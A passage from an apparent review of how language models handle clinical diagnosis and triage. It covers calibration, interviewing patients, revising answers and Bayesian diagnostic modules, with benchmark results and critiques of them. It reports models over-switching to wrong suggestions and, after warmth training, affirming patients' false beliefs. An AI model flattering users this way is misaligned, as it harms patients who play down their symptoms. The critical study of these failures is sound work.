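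Agreement between a model's confidence and its action also means little if the confidence merely reflects the choice. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) separates the effect of the choice from the effect of being correct. On factual questions, Gemma 3's stated confidence differed greatly depending on whether it answered or abstained (effect size 0.351, where 1 is the maximum). Whether it was correct made almost no further difference (0.002). A clinician who saw high confidence next to a firm recommendation would learn little from that confidence about whether the recommendation was right.

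### Mentioning the right step without taking it

Some models mention the correct next step in their reasoning, but their final decision does not reflect it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the knowledge-to-action gap in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. They tested nine models on 2,005 cancer decisions, 1,586 from US treatment guidelines and the rest from published cases of colorectal cancer. The gap appeared in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. It was largest in cautious models such as Qwen 3.6-Plus, which often listed the right treatment among several and then asked for more information.

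Zhang and colleagues describe these as failures of decision, not of knowledge, but the evidence for this is weak. A model that lists four treatments will often include the right one without having any reason to prefer it, and the researchers did not ask the models for probabilities. The scoring is also hard to interpret, because they say that items with several permitted treatments require the model to choose one, but elsewhere they count the same items among those where it should first ask for more information.

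The results on decisiveness are more worrying. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went ahead with a treatment or referral in 27% and 33% of items, compared with 5% to 9% for the other seven models. On the guideline items, they acted when they should have stopped for more information, or chose a treatment before confirming the patient was eligible, 20.6% and 20.9% of the time, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the others. The two decisive models were no more accurate overall. GPT-5.5 got 30% of the guideline items fully right and Gemini 16%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, got 37%.

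Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for evidence 155 times, but its successor did so only 4 times. A hospital that tested the older model therefore could not assume that an upgrade would be as cautious. However, the benchmark favours caution, because about 84% of the guideline items call for more information, by the researchers' count. A model that always asked for more information would never make these unsafe commitments, but it would be useless for the remaining items.

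Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, found a much larger gap. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 clinical guidelines and had a language model write a conversation around each one. In the detection task, the tested model read the conversation and had to identify the recommendation in it. In the adherence task, the researchers cut the conversation off just before the simulated clinician applied the recommendation, and checked whether the model's next reply was consistent with it. Across eight models, detection ranged from 71% to 90% and adherence from 22% to 63%. The table also shows the results for 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause death or severe harm within hours or days:

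| Model | Detection, all | Adherence, all | Detection, safety-critical | Adherence, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 63% | 87% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 50% | 94% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 42% | 90% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 22% | 83% | 17% |

All eight models were better at detecting safety-critical recommendations than recommendations in general, but worse at following them. In the detection task, the recommendation is already in the text, so a model can find it by reading carefully, without having known it beforehand. The adherence task requires the model to recall the recommendation, see that it applies and include it in a single reply, so a model that first asked a sensible question could fail. Tan and colleagues interpret the overall gap between detection and adherence as one between knowing guidelines and applying them. The low adherence is a concern for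 conversational systems, but the gap does not show how often a model had the right recommendation available and failed to act on it. To measure that, researchers would have to give a model the same shortened conversation in two separate contexts, asking in one which recommendation applies and in the other for the next reply.

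## What goes wrong when the evidence comes through a conversation?

Most of the tests described so far gave the model a finished description of the patient. In a conversation, the model has to build that description one question at a time. It has to choose what to ask, work out what it means when the patient hasn't mentioned something, revise the probabilities after each answer, and stop when no further answer could change the decision. A model that is well calibrated on complete case descriptions may still do any of these badly.

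### What a patient's silence is worth

Suppose the headache patient describes her pain but says nothing about how it started. The more often patients with a sudden onset mention it without being asked, the more her silence should lower the probability of a bleed.

Suppose half of them do, whether they have a bleed or a migraine. Of the 180 bleed patients with a sudden onset, 90 mention it and 90 do not. Of the 80 migraine patients with a sudden onset, 40 mention it and 40 do not. That leaves 870 silent patients, of whom 110 have a bleed, so silence lowers the probability from 20% to 12.6%. A denial after asking lowers it to 2.7%. The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.55/0.95, or 0.58, which is much weaker evidence against a bleed than the denial's 1/9. Other rates of volunteering give other answers:

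| Patients with a sudden onset who mention it unprompted | Probability of a bleed after silence |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Half | 12.6% |
| Nine in ten | 5.0% |
| All | 2.7% |

Silence is equivalent to a denial only in the bottom row. Treating it as a denial in any other row is an error, although at a 2% threshold the error does no harm by itself, because the patient would be scanned at either probability, 12.6% after silence or 2.7% after a denial. The error does harm once the model adds more evidence. An independent finding that halves the odds would lower the probability to 1.4% after a denial but only to 6.7% after silence. A model that treated silence as a denial would then send these patients home, although one in 15 of them has a bleed.

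Asking about the onset would divide the 870 silent patients into 130 who say yes, with a 69% probability of a bleed, and 740 who say no, with a 2.7% probability. The software could also stop without asking if it sent all 870 for a scan, since stopping early is dangerous mainly when the software reassures patients by default.

Choosing which question to ask is hard because the answer about onset changes the decision only in combination with other findings. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that a program that always asks the most informative question next can do worse than one that plans several questions ahead.

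A model might learn from its training text to treat a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned as one she has denied. A doctor who writes up a severe headache will normally record a sudden onset if there was one, so the bottom row of the table is nearly right for written case notes. A model calibrated to such notes would misread a patient typing on her phone. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments below tests it.

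### Thin histories and firm answers

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) tested how models' answers change as a headache history becomes less complete. They created 1,000 simulated patients spread evenly across 33 headache and facial pain diagnoses. A scripted doctor asked each patient the same standard questions, and a small language model phrased the answers in different styles, from terse to rambling. Each transcript contained 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the full history. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini then read the transcripts and answered separate questions about diagnosis, tests, drugs and urgency.

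With a full history, GPT-5.2's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 97.5% of the time. With a fifth of the history, both models still listed migraine for every patient who had it, but they listed subarachnoid haemorrhage or meningitis for no more than half of the patients who had it.

For three tests (CT, MRI and lumbar puncture, which samples the fluid around the spinal cord), the models could answer yes or no, or answer that it was inappropriate to decide on the information available. For urgency, they had to choose emergency care, review within 48 hours, routine follow-up or self-management. Auger and Scott counted routine follow-up and self-management as unsafe for a patient with a life- or sight-threatening condition.

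| | Full history | 20% of the history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: inappropriate to decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5-mini: inappropriate to decide on a test | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2: unsafe triage of emergencies | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5-mini: unsafe triage of emergencies | 9.3% | 54.8% |

Auger and Scott conclude that the models equate an absence of evidence with an absence of disease. The triage figures are weaker support for this than they seem. About a fifth of the simulated patients had an emergency, far more than in general practice, but the transcripts contained no information about this rate. Every transcript also ended with a statement that the neurological examination was normal. A model using ordinary disease rates could reasonably classify most of these sparse histories as low-risk. Each level of completeness also included only about 40 emergencies.

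The results on tests are harder to excuse. Whether a patient with a suspected subarachnoid haemorrhage needs a lumbar puncture depends on whether at least 12 hours have passed since the headache began. When the transcript left out the time of onset, both models still gave firm answers for or against the procedure. No assumption about disease rates can supply a missing time, and the option to say so was in the prompt. (Auger and Scott's most alarming figure, that at the two lowest levels of completeness the models advised against every lumbar puncture for subarachnoid haemorrhage, appears to rest on only a handful of patients.)

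They also report that GPT-5.2 listed about 5.3 diagnoses regardless of how much of the history it had. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a model given less history could list the same diagnoses but spread its probability more evenly among them. A more practical worry is that GPT-5-mini recommended codeine, an opioid that doctors generally avoid for headache, in 9.5% of cases when given the full history and 21.7% when given a fifth of it.

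Auger and Scott, and also Sivanathan and colleagues, write that good clinicians lower their threshold for investigation when a history is incomplete. In Pauker and Kassirer's model, the threshold depends only on the harms and benefits, so an incomplete history should not change it. The incomplete history instead leaves the probability higher, at 12.6% rather than 2.7%, and so further above the threshold. A developer who told a model to be more cautious in general would cause many unneeded scans, whereas getting the model to correctly weigh what a patient has not mentioned would lead to scans only for patients whose risk is still high.

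Some of these errors may come from the evaluation format rather than the models. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticize another experiment, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. They object that it forced the model to pick one of four letters and suppressed clarifying questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. The objection applies equally to Auger and Scott's triage question, but not to their questions about tests, where the models could decline to decide and rarely did. The errors on those questions must therefore come mostly from the models themselves.

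Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Griot and colleagues in which almost no model recognised that missing information had made a question unanswerable. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, 2026) also reports overconfidence when clinical information is missing.

### When people describe the symptoms themselves

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied real people, who can forget or misunderstand questions, unlike scripted doctors and simulated patients. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, which included a subarachnoid haemorrhage and a clot in the lung. Participants had to say which health service they would need, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions had led them to that choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to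 use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used a model. The groups with and without a model were about equally good at choosing a health service, and all of them tended to underestimate the urgency.

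The chat logs show where the information was lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one while chatting with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the scenario and the model's suggestions, and by at least another 34 between those suggestions and the participant's final answer. More than half of the loss therefore came after the model had named a relevant condition.

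Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find the causes of the first loss. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and more symptoms came out later in only seven of those. Patients often can't tell which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. Some errors were plainly the model's. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

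The second loss has more to do with how the models presented their suggestions. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". A list stating how probable and how dangerous each condition was might have helped, if the probabilities were accurate.

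The models date from 2024, and the participants were imagining symptoms they had read about. A newer model might ask better questions, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or more chaotically. It isn't clear that either change would prevent the second loss.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and they did well on different scenarios. Testing a system with simulated patients can therefore make it look safer than it would be with the public, and may not show which conditions it handles worst.

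### What a structured interview changes

The best evidence in favour of language models comes from a much larger trial in which people described their own symptoms. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, mostly researchers at Google, recruited users of the Fitbit health app in the United States, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation. The system was built on Google's Gemini, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of instructions for it:

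- In the base version, Gemini 2.0 Flash simply responded to what the user chose to say, as consumer chatbots do by default.
- Two versions conducted the standard interview that medical schools teach, covering matters such as location, onset and severity. One asked fixed questions, and the other could rephrase or skip them.
- Two versions chose their own questions over several turns. One showed a provisional list of diagnoses after every turn, and the other only at the end.

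The researchers counted a conversation as accurate if the model's top five diagnoses included the diagnosis the person later reported receiving from a health professional. All four interviewing versions beat the base version, by an average of 27.6%. The versions with standard questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

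This suggests that much of the failure to ask comes from the system built around the network rather than the network itself, since different instructions were enough to make a chatbot collect information instead of waiting for it. Sivanathan and colleagues accept the result but attribute it to the added instructions rather than the training objective. That distinction may not matter to a hospital buying the software, as long as the finished product asks for the information it needs.

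Breda and colleagues also compared the model with doctors on 517 of the conversations. Two of three family physicians read each transcript, with the model's diagnoses removed, and wrote their own lists of five. The third judged all the lists without knowing who had written them. The model's list was more likely than the doctors' lists to include the reported diagnosis (odds ratio 2.56), and the judge ranked it best in more than half the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. Its advantage was greatest on transcripts that left the doctors unsure of their own diagnoses.

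That last result seems to contradict Auger and Scott, but the two experiments reward different behaviour. When information is limited, the best way to get an everyday illness into a list of five is to name the most common illnesses that fit. Breda and colleagues suggest that the model may partly be doing this. The same strategy will miss a rare emergency unless the model reserves a place on the list for one, and Breda and colleagues' accuracy measure gives no extra credit for doing so.

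The trial has other limitations as evidence about safety. Only 1,228 people reported a usable diagnosis, and the researchers had no medical records to check it against. They excluded conversations that an automated check flagged as too thin to support any diagnosis, which are the ones where missing information matters most. The physicians could read the answers but not ask their own questions, so the trial compared how they and the model interpreted answers, not how they conducted interviews. The trial also assessed only the model's list, not what people did with it afterwards. In that respect it resembles the middle stage of Bean and colleagues' experiment, where models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of chats.

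Asking more questions does not always help. Sivanathan and colleagues cite MediQ, a 2024 benchmark in which prompting a model to gather more of the history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. Extra information can't lower the average accuracy of a decision-maker who follows Bayes' theorem, because they can always ignore it, so the drop points to a fault in how the model used the answers. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, but the result is a reason to measure whether a system's questions improve its decisions, not just how many it asks.

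### Revising an answer

After each answer, the model has to change its probabilities in the right direction and by the right amount. Some answers should not change them at all, such as a finding that is equally common in both diseases and so has a likelihood ratio of 1. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*, that tested how models revise a clinical judgement after receiving new information. Leading models did worse than senior physicians, were overconfident, and rarely chose the option that the new information made no difference.

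Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the size of such revisions, though not in medicine, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and read each model's confidence from its calibrated token probabilities. A second prompt then gave the answer of another, fictitious model and that model's supposed accuracy. The researchers either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model.

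The correct response to an adviser who disagrees is easy to work out. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7 for the original answer. A model that was 80% confident should fall from odds of 4 to odds of 1.7, or 63%, and keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched far too readily:

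| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Supporting advice changed it by about the right amount.

Leaving the first answer visible had the opposite effect. Opposing advice then made Gemma switch answers in 39% of cases rather than 85%. With no advice, the visible answer raised Gemma's confidence to 21 points above the correct level. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies.

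In a chat, the model's input normally includes its own earlier answers. If a triage tool prints "probably migraine" in its second message, the model may treat that line as evidence for migraine from then on, although nobody has learned anything new. If the patient then objects, the model may give the objection too much weight. The two errors can partly cancel out, but a clinician can hardly rely on that.

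Part of this problem comes from the interface, which developers can change. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model how confident it was. A developer could similarly remove earlier diagnoses from the transcript before asking for an updated probability. In Breda and colleagues' trial, the version that showed provisional diagnoses after every turn still did better than the base version, so committing to a diagnosis early did not cancel out the benefit of asking questions.

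Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!*, tested 17 models on medical questions turned into conversations. In one version, the model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. The other wrong answers then came up one at a time, and the model could stick or switch. In a second version, the researchers removed the right answer, so that the model should have chosen "None of the above" and kept to it. In a third, a model that had chosen "None of the above" got one further suggestion, which was either right or wrong. The table shows results on difficult cases from the journals of the American Medical Association:

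| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer when all options appear together | 78.5% | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| Right answer chosen and kept to the end | 76.2% | 52.5% | 37.8% |
| "None of the above" chosen and kept to the end | 49.0% | 19.2% | 25.8% |
| Switched from it to a right suggestion | 92.9% | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| Switched from it to a wrong suggestion | 20.1% | 53.0% | 59.7% |

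GPT-5.2 hardly ever abandoned a correct answer, so that failure has more to do with older and smaller models than with language models in general. All three models had more trouble sticking with an abstention than with a correct answer. The format may explain some of this, because exam questions nearly always include the correct answer, and a model that has learned this will assign a low probability to "None of the above". But a patient who suggests one condition after another puts the model in much the same situation, and the safe response may be to keep saying that none of them fits.

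The last two rows also show how strongly a model's agreement supports a suggestion. Suppose a doctor thinks her own suggestion has a 20% chance of being right, and a model that had rejected the previous suggestion accepts hers. GPT-5.2 is 4.6 times as likely to accept a right suggestion as a wrong one, so its agreement should raise her estimate to 54%. For GPT-4o the ratio is only 1.8, so her estimate should rise only to 31%. On questions from the US licensing exam, GPT-5.2's ratio was 22, because it accepted only 4.2% of wrong suggestions. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it was only about 4.1, so a doctor can't assume that the model's agreement is equally strong evidence on different sets of questions.

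### When the patient or the record is wrong

Some of what a model reads in a conversation is false. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Omar and colleagues inserted an invented laboratory value, physical sign or disease into each prompt. The models based further reasoning on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and on what the researchers did to prevent it. Sivanathan and colleagues also cite a larger benchmark of 10,932 questions, where adding one plausible falsehood lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%.

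What these figures show about a model depends on which detail was made up. A model with good medical knowledge should catch a made-up disease. But neither a model nor a doctor can tell from the text alone that a potassium level is made up, because most values in real records are correct. The model should still ask for a repeat test when a surprising value would change the treatment.

Patients also offer their own explanations, such as "it's probably just stress". If people with bleeds say this about as often as people with migraine do, the remark has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should not change the headache patient's probability of a bleed. But Sivanathan and colleagues report that training models to be warmer can make them more likely to affirm a user's false belief, especially when the user is distressed. If a model accepts the stress explanation for this reason, the fault lies in post-training,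 where developers rewarded a manner that patients like, and the harm falls on patients who play down their symptoms.

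## Does a separate Bayesian module make better decisions?

MoBayes clearly beats standalone models when its probabilities come from the same synthetic population as the test patients. When a language model supplies the probabilities, MoBayes roughly matches the best standalone models at a much lower cost. No experiment on MoBayes has tested the kind of decision the headache patient needs, because a missed emergency counted as no worse than any other error in any of them.

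### How MoBayes runs a consultation

The language model in MoBayes has only two jobs, phrasing the questions and coding the replies. A separate program does the rest, using a knowledge base. This is a table that holds a prior probability for each disease and, for each disease d and finding f, the probability P(v | d) of each value v the finding can take, usually yes or no. A consultation then runs as follows:

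1. The program sets the posterior b(d) equal to the prior.
2. The patient describes the problem, and the language model turns each finding she mentions into a feature, a value and a confidence c. The program updates the posterior on each one.
3. The program selects the question with the highest expected information gain, and the language model puts it into everyday words.
4. Simple text rules, or the language model if the reply is ambiguous, convert the answer into a value and a confidence. The program updates the posterior again.
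5. After a minimum number of questions (12 on the main benchmark), the program stops as soon as the most probable disease reaches a threshold τ, and outputs that disease. If it runs out of questions first, it abstains.

The update in steps 2 and 4 extends Bayes' theorem to uncertain answers, which Kesmen and colleagues call soft evidence:

new b(d) ∝ b(d) × [c × P(v | d) + (1 − c)]

The results are then rescaled to add up to one. With c = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with c = 0 the answer has no effect. For the headache patient, who starts with a 20% probability of a bleed, it works out like this:

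| Reply about a sudden onset | c | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm yes | 1 | 9 | 69% |
| A yes that takes some interpretation | 0.8 | 3.3 | 45% |
| "I think so" | 0.5 | 1.7 | 30% |
| A hesitant no | 0.5 | 0.58 | 12.6% |
| A firm no | 1 | 0.11 | 2.7% |

Kesmen and colleagues chose the values of c without measuring how often patients who say "I think so" are right. At c = 0.5, no answer can more than double the odds of one disease against another, no matter how strongly the finding would favor that disease if it were certain.

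Silence would lower the probability to 12.6%, the same as a hesitant no, if half of the patients with a sudden onset would have mentioned it. The formula weights silence correctly when c is the share of these patients who would have volunteered the symptom. MoBayes does not use the formula this way. Its prompt instructs the language model not to infer anything from silence, so the probability stays at 20%. This error is cautious, since it avoids treating silence as a denial.

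MoBayes handles volunteered information less well once the questions begin, because it extracts only the answer to the question it has just asked. If it asks about nausea and the patient replies, "A little, but the pain hit me all at once," it discards the second half of her reply.

### Choosing the next question

Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the diagnosis that a question is expected to bring. The program measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

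H(b) = −Σ b(d) log₂ b(d)

EIG(f) = H(b) − Σ P(v) × H(b after answer v)

The second sum runs over the possible answers, and P(v) is the probability of each answer under the current posterior. At a 20% probability of a bleed, the entropy is 0.72 bits. There is a 26% chance that the patient says yes to a sudden onset. A yes raises the probability of a bleed to 69%, which is closer to an even split, so the entropy rises to 0.89 bits. If she says no, the entropy falls to 0.18 bits. The weighted average of the two is 0.36 bits, so asking the question reduces the entropy by 0.36 bits on average.

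Suppose 70% of bleed patients and 60% of migraine patients have nausea. Either answer would leave the probability of a bleed near 20%, so asking about nausea would provide only 0.005 bits of information. MoBayes would therefore ask about the onset first. A language model could also have picked that question, but a reviewer can check the numbers that determine MoBayes's choice.

The rule is greedy, meaning it looks only one question ahead. *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rule in a similar system, in which the language model normally reads the posterior and chooses the question itself. The greedy rule did worse in six of eight comparisons. With Qwen3 32B on synthetic patients, the right diagnosis ranked first in 41% of cases under the greedy rule, 53% when the model chose the question given the posterior, and 52% when it had no Bayesian network.

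Kesmen and colleagues also tested giving their own rule extra weight for separating the three leading diseases. Accuracy rose from 76% to 88% with a moderate extra weight but fell to 72% with a larger one. With 50 patients, some of that variation is noise.

### The results on simulated patients

Kesmen and colleagues compared six versions of MoBayes, each with a different inexpensive language model, against six larger models that ran the whole consultation alone. Two of the three tests used synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset, played by two simulators. One simulator used personas adapted from the PatientSim system, and the other came from MEDDxAgent, a rival diagnostic system. The third test, AgentClinic-MedQA, used cases based on exam questions.

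The main measure combines selective accuracy, which is accuracy on the cases where a system commits to a diagnosis, with coverage, the share of cases where it commits. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × selective accuracy × coverage / (selective accuracy + coverage)

The table shows some of the results, with 50 patients per test:

| System | DDXPlus (PatientSim) | DDXPlus (MEDDxAgent) | AgentClinic-MedQA |
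|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes, GPT-5.4-nano | 88.0 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| MoBayes, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 85.5 | 91.4 | 88.3 |
| MoBayes, Gemma 4 31B | 74.5 | 90.3 | 78.4 |
| MoBayes, GPT-OSS-20B | 76.8 | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 70.4 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 75.7 | 77.3 | 80.4 |

On the first test, the best version of MoBayes named the right disease in 78% of all cases, compared with 60% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It cost about 1.4 US cents per patient, compared with 20 cents for GPT-5.4 and 25 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

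The paper's text overstates these results. It says every version of MoBayes scored above every standalone model on DDXPlus, but with PatientSim, the versions with Gemma and Llama-4-Scout (73.3) scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also says every version beat every standalone model on at least two of the three tests, but the versions with Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B each beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on only one.

The samples are also small. On the first test, the 95% confidence interval is 80 to 95 for the best version's score and 65 to 85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Three experiments in the paper appear to use the same MoBayes setup, which got 78%, 76% and 70% of these patients right.

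Kesmen and colleagues tuned the threshold τ on the same 50 patients they scored. This hardly matters for the main result, since the best version would have scored about 88 with no threshold. The score was highest at τ = 20%, so the program committed to a diagnosis even when it gave it only a one in five chance.

The score encourages this because it penalises abstention heavily. A system that diagnoses everyone and is wrong 22% of the time scores 88, while one that diagnoses 60% of patients, makes no mistakes and refers the rest to a doctor scores 75. The second is safer for a tool that talks to patients directly.

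### Better reasoning or better information?

On DDXPlus, MoBayes had a large information advantage over the standalone models. Kesmen and colleagues filled its knowledge base by counting findings in about 1.03 million training records, and the test patients came from the same synthetic population. The standalone models had only their general medical knowledge and did not see the list of 49 possible diseases.

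In *DDXPlus*, Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) made these patients by drawing a disease for each from a medical knowledge base. They then drew the symptoms and risk factors independently of one another given the disease, age and sex, except where the knowledge base specified a link. MoBayes assumes nearly the same independence, so the test patients suit it unusually well.

They also set a minimum of 10% and a maximum of 100% on the disease rates, so that a few common illnesses would not dominate. The resulting frequencies do not match any clinic's, although Kesmen and colleagues describe them as reflecting real-world disease frequency. Finally, they discarded any patient whose disease a commercial diagnostic program failed to list, which probably removed many of the unusual presentations that are hardest to diagnose.

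Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained two neural networks on DDXPlus to ask for findings and then predict the disease. The networks were right for 97% and 99% of patients, and one needed fewer than seven questions on average. Their accuracy is not directly comparable with MoBayes's because they received coded answers rather than conversation, but it suggests that data from the same population is enough for high accuracy on DDXPlus, with or without Bayes' theorem.

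Kesmen and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran a test with equal knowledge. A large language model supplied the probabilities for 18 diseases and, in a separate step, the probabilities used to generate the patients. The same large model then competed as a standalone doctor against MoBayes with a small model from the same family. The table gives the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly and the combined scores:

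| System | Correct | Score, all | Score, common diseases | Score, rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes, GPT-5.4-nano | 70% | 83 | 83 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 72% | 84 | 95 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4-nano alone | 52% | 48 | 70 | 29 |
| MoBayes, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64% | 78 | 69 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 70% | 83 | 88 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite alone | 62% | 75 | 82 | 71 |

The large models did better on their own than MoBayes did using their knowledge, but only by one to three patients out of 50, so the fairest reading is a tie. Either way, the paper's conclusion that MoBayes "still outperforms the standalone system" in this test is wrong for the large models. The module did help the two small models, one greatly and the other barely.

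Even a tie may overstate how well MoBayes performs against the standalone models. The researchers generated each patient's findings by separate random draws, so the patients fit MoBayes's independence assumption exactly. MoBayes also chose from the 18 diseases in its table, while the standalone models had to name a disease from memory.

The advantage on rare diseases is real in these data but hard to interpret, because the researchers included at least one patient with each disease, which made rare diseases much more common in the test than in an emergency department. A doctor who correctly favours common diseases would do worse on such a sample. When Kesmen and colleagues replaced MoBayes's own priors with equal ones on DDXPlus, accuracy rose from 62% to 77% on rare diseases and fell from 76% to 65% on moderately common ones, while overall accuracy stayed at 70%.

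In another test, AgentClinic-MedQA, the systems had nearly equal knowledge because GPT-5.4-nano supplied the probabilities for MoBayes, coded the replies and also ran the rival systems. With 100 patients, MoBayes scored 83. The same model given a standard instruction to reason step by step scored 84, and a version of MEDDxAgent, which gives several roles to one model, scored 89. The confidence intervals overlap, but there is no sign that the module helped.

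On DDXPlus, by contrast, MoBayes scored 90 and the best rival using GPT-5.4-nano scored 74. That rival followed a prompt to state prior probabilities and update them with likelihood ratios in words. Telling this small model to reason like a Bayesian therefore worked less well than using a program with a good table. Kesmen and colleagues did not test the obvious middle option of asking a large standalone model for a probability and applying a threshold to it.

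MoBayes also depends on how well its table fits the patients. With the table from GPT-5.4, accuracy fell from 70% on patients generated by GPT-5.4 to 52% on patients generated by Gemini. With the table from Gemini, it fell from 64% on Gemini's patients to 42% on GPT-5.4's. Much of the loss came from missing entries, as the tables covered only 43% and 59% of the other model's findings. Where the two tables overlapped, their probabilities agreed closely. A hospital would face the same problem whenever its patients mentioned symptoms missing from the table.

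### A separate test with hospital notes

Saley and colleagues provide larger samples and some more realistic cases. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash build Bayesian networks from sets of 66 to 144 patient notes, medical reference pages and its own estimates of the probabilities. A language model then interviewed simulated patients with or without the network's posterior. Unlike in MoBayes, the language model made the final diagnosis. The table shows how often the right disease came first, without and then with the network:

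| Language model | 882 DDXPlus patients | 197 lung patients from hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37% → 47% | 36% → 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% → 48% | 38% → 49% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52% → 53% | 46% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% → 67% | 63% → 64% |

The network helped small models by about ten percentage points and larger ones hardly at all. On a third set of patients, with four abdominal conditions, it lowered Gemini's accuracy from 79% to 75%. Gemini did much worse with the network when its list of diagnoses left out the right one, so suggestions from a weaker system can make a strong model less accurate.

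Accuracy improved more when Saley and colleagues replaced the generated network with one based on a million DDXPlus patients, rising to 62% for Qwen3 4B and 63% for Qwen3 8B. This supports the view that much of MoBayes's lead on DDXPlus comes from its data.

A hospital might still prefer a small model with a Bayesian module. It can run on the hospital's own computers, which keeps records private, and a cheaper system with the same accuracy is an improvement. But these advantages don't show that language models cannot do the reasoning.

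### Are the module's probabilities calibrated?

An explicit posterior can be inaccurate. Kesmen and colleagues describe MoBayes's probabilities as calibrated but report no calibration curve. Their results at different thresholds allow a rough check. With GPT-5.4-nano, the program gave 32 of the 50 DDXPlus patients a diagnosis with a posterior of at least 95%, and four of those diagnoses were wrong. If the probabilities were calibrated, we would expect at most 1.6 errors on average. Five of the six versions fell short of 95% accuracy at this threshold. These results suggest overconfidence even on patients who suit the method, but the samples are too small to prove it.

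Saley and colleagues measured calibration and found that their networks were badly overconfident. They corrected this by dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by a temperature, as a language model's developers do with logits. The best temperature was about 5 for DDXPlus and 7 for the lung patients. At a temperature of 5, a 99% probability for one of two diseases becomes 71%. The correction lowered a version of the Brier score for the top diagnosis from 0.39 to 0.22 on DDXPlus and from 0.44 to 0.18 on the lung patients.

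One likely cause is the way their network handles missing links. If it has no link between a disease and a symptom, it uses a probability of only 0.1% that the disease produces the symptom. If the network had left out the link between migraine and a sudden onset, a yes from the headache patient would have a likelihood ratio of 900 instead of 9 and would raise the probability of a bleed to 99.6%. MoBayes limits this error by setting a minimum probability of about 1% for yes-or-no findings.

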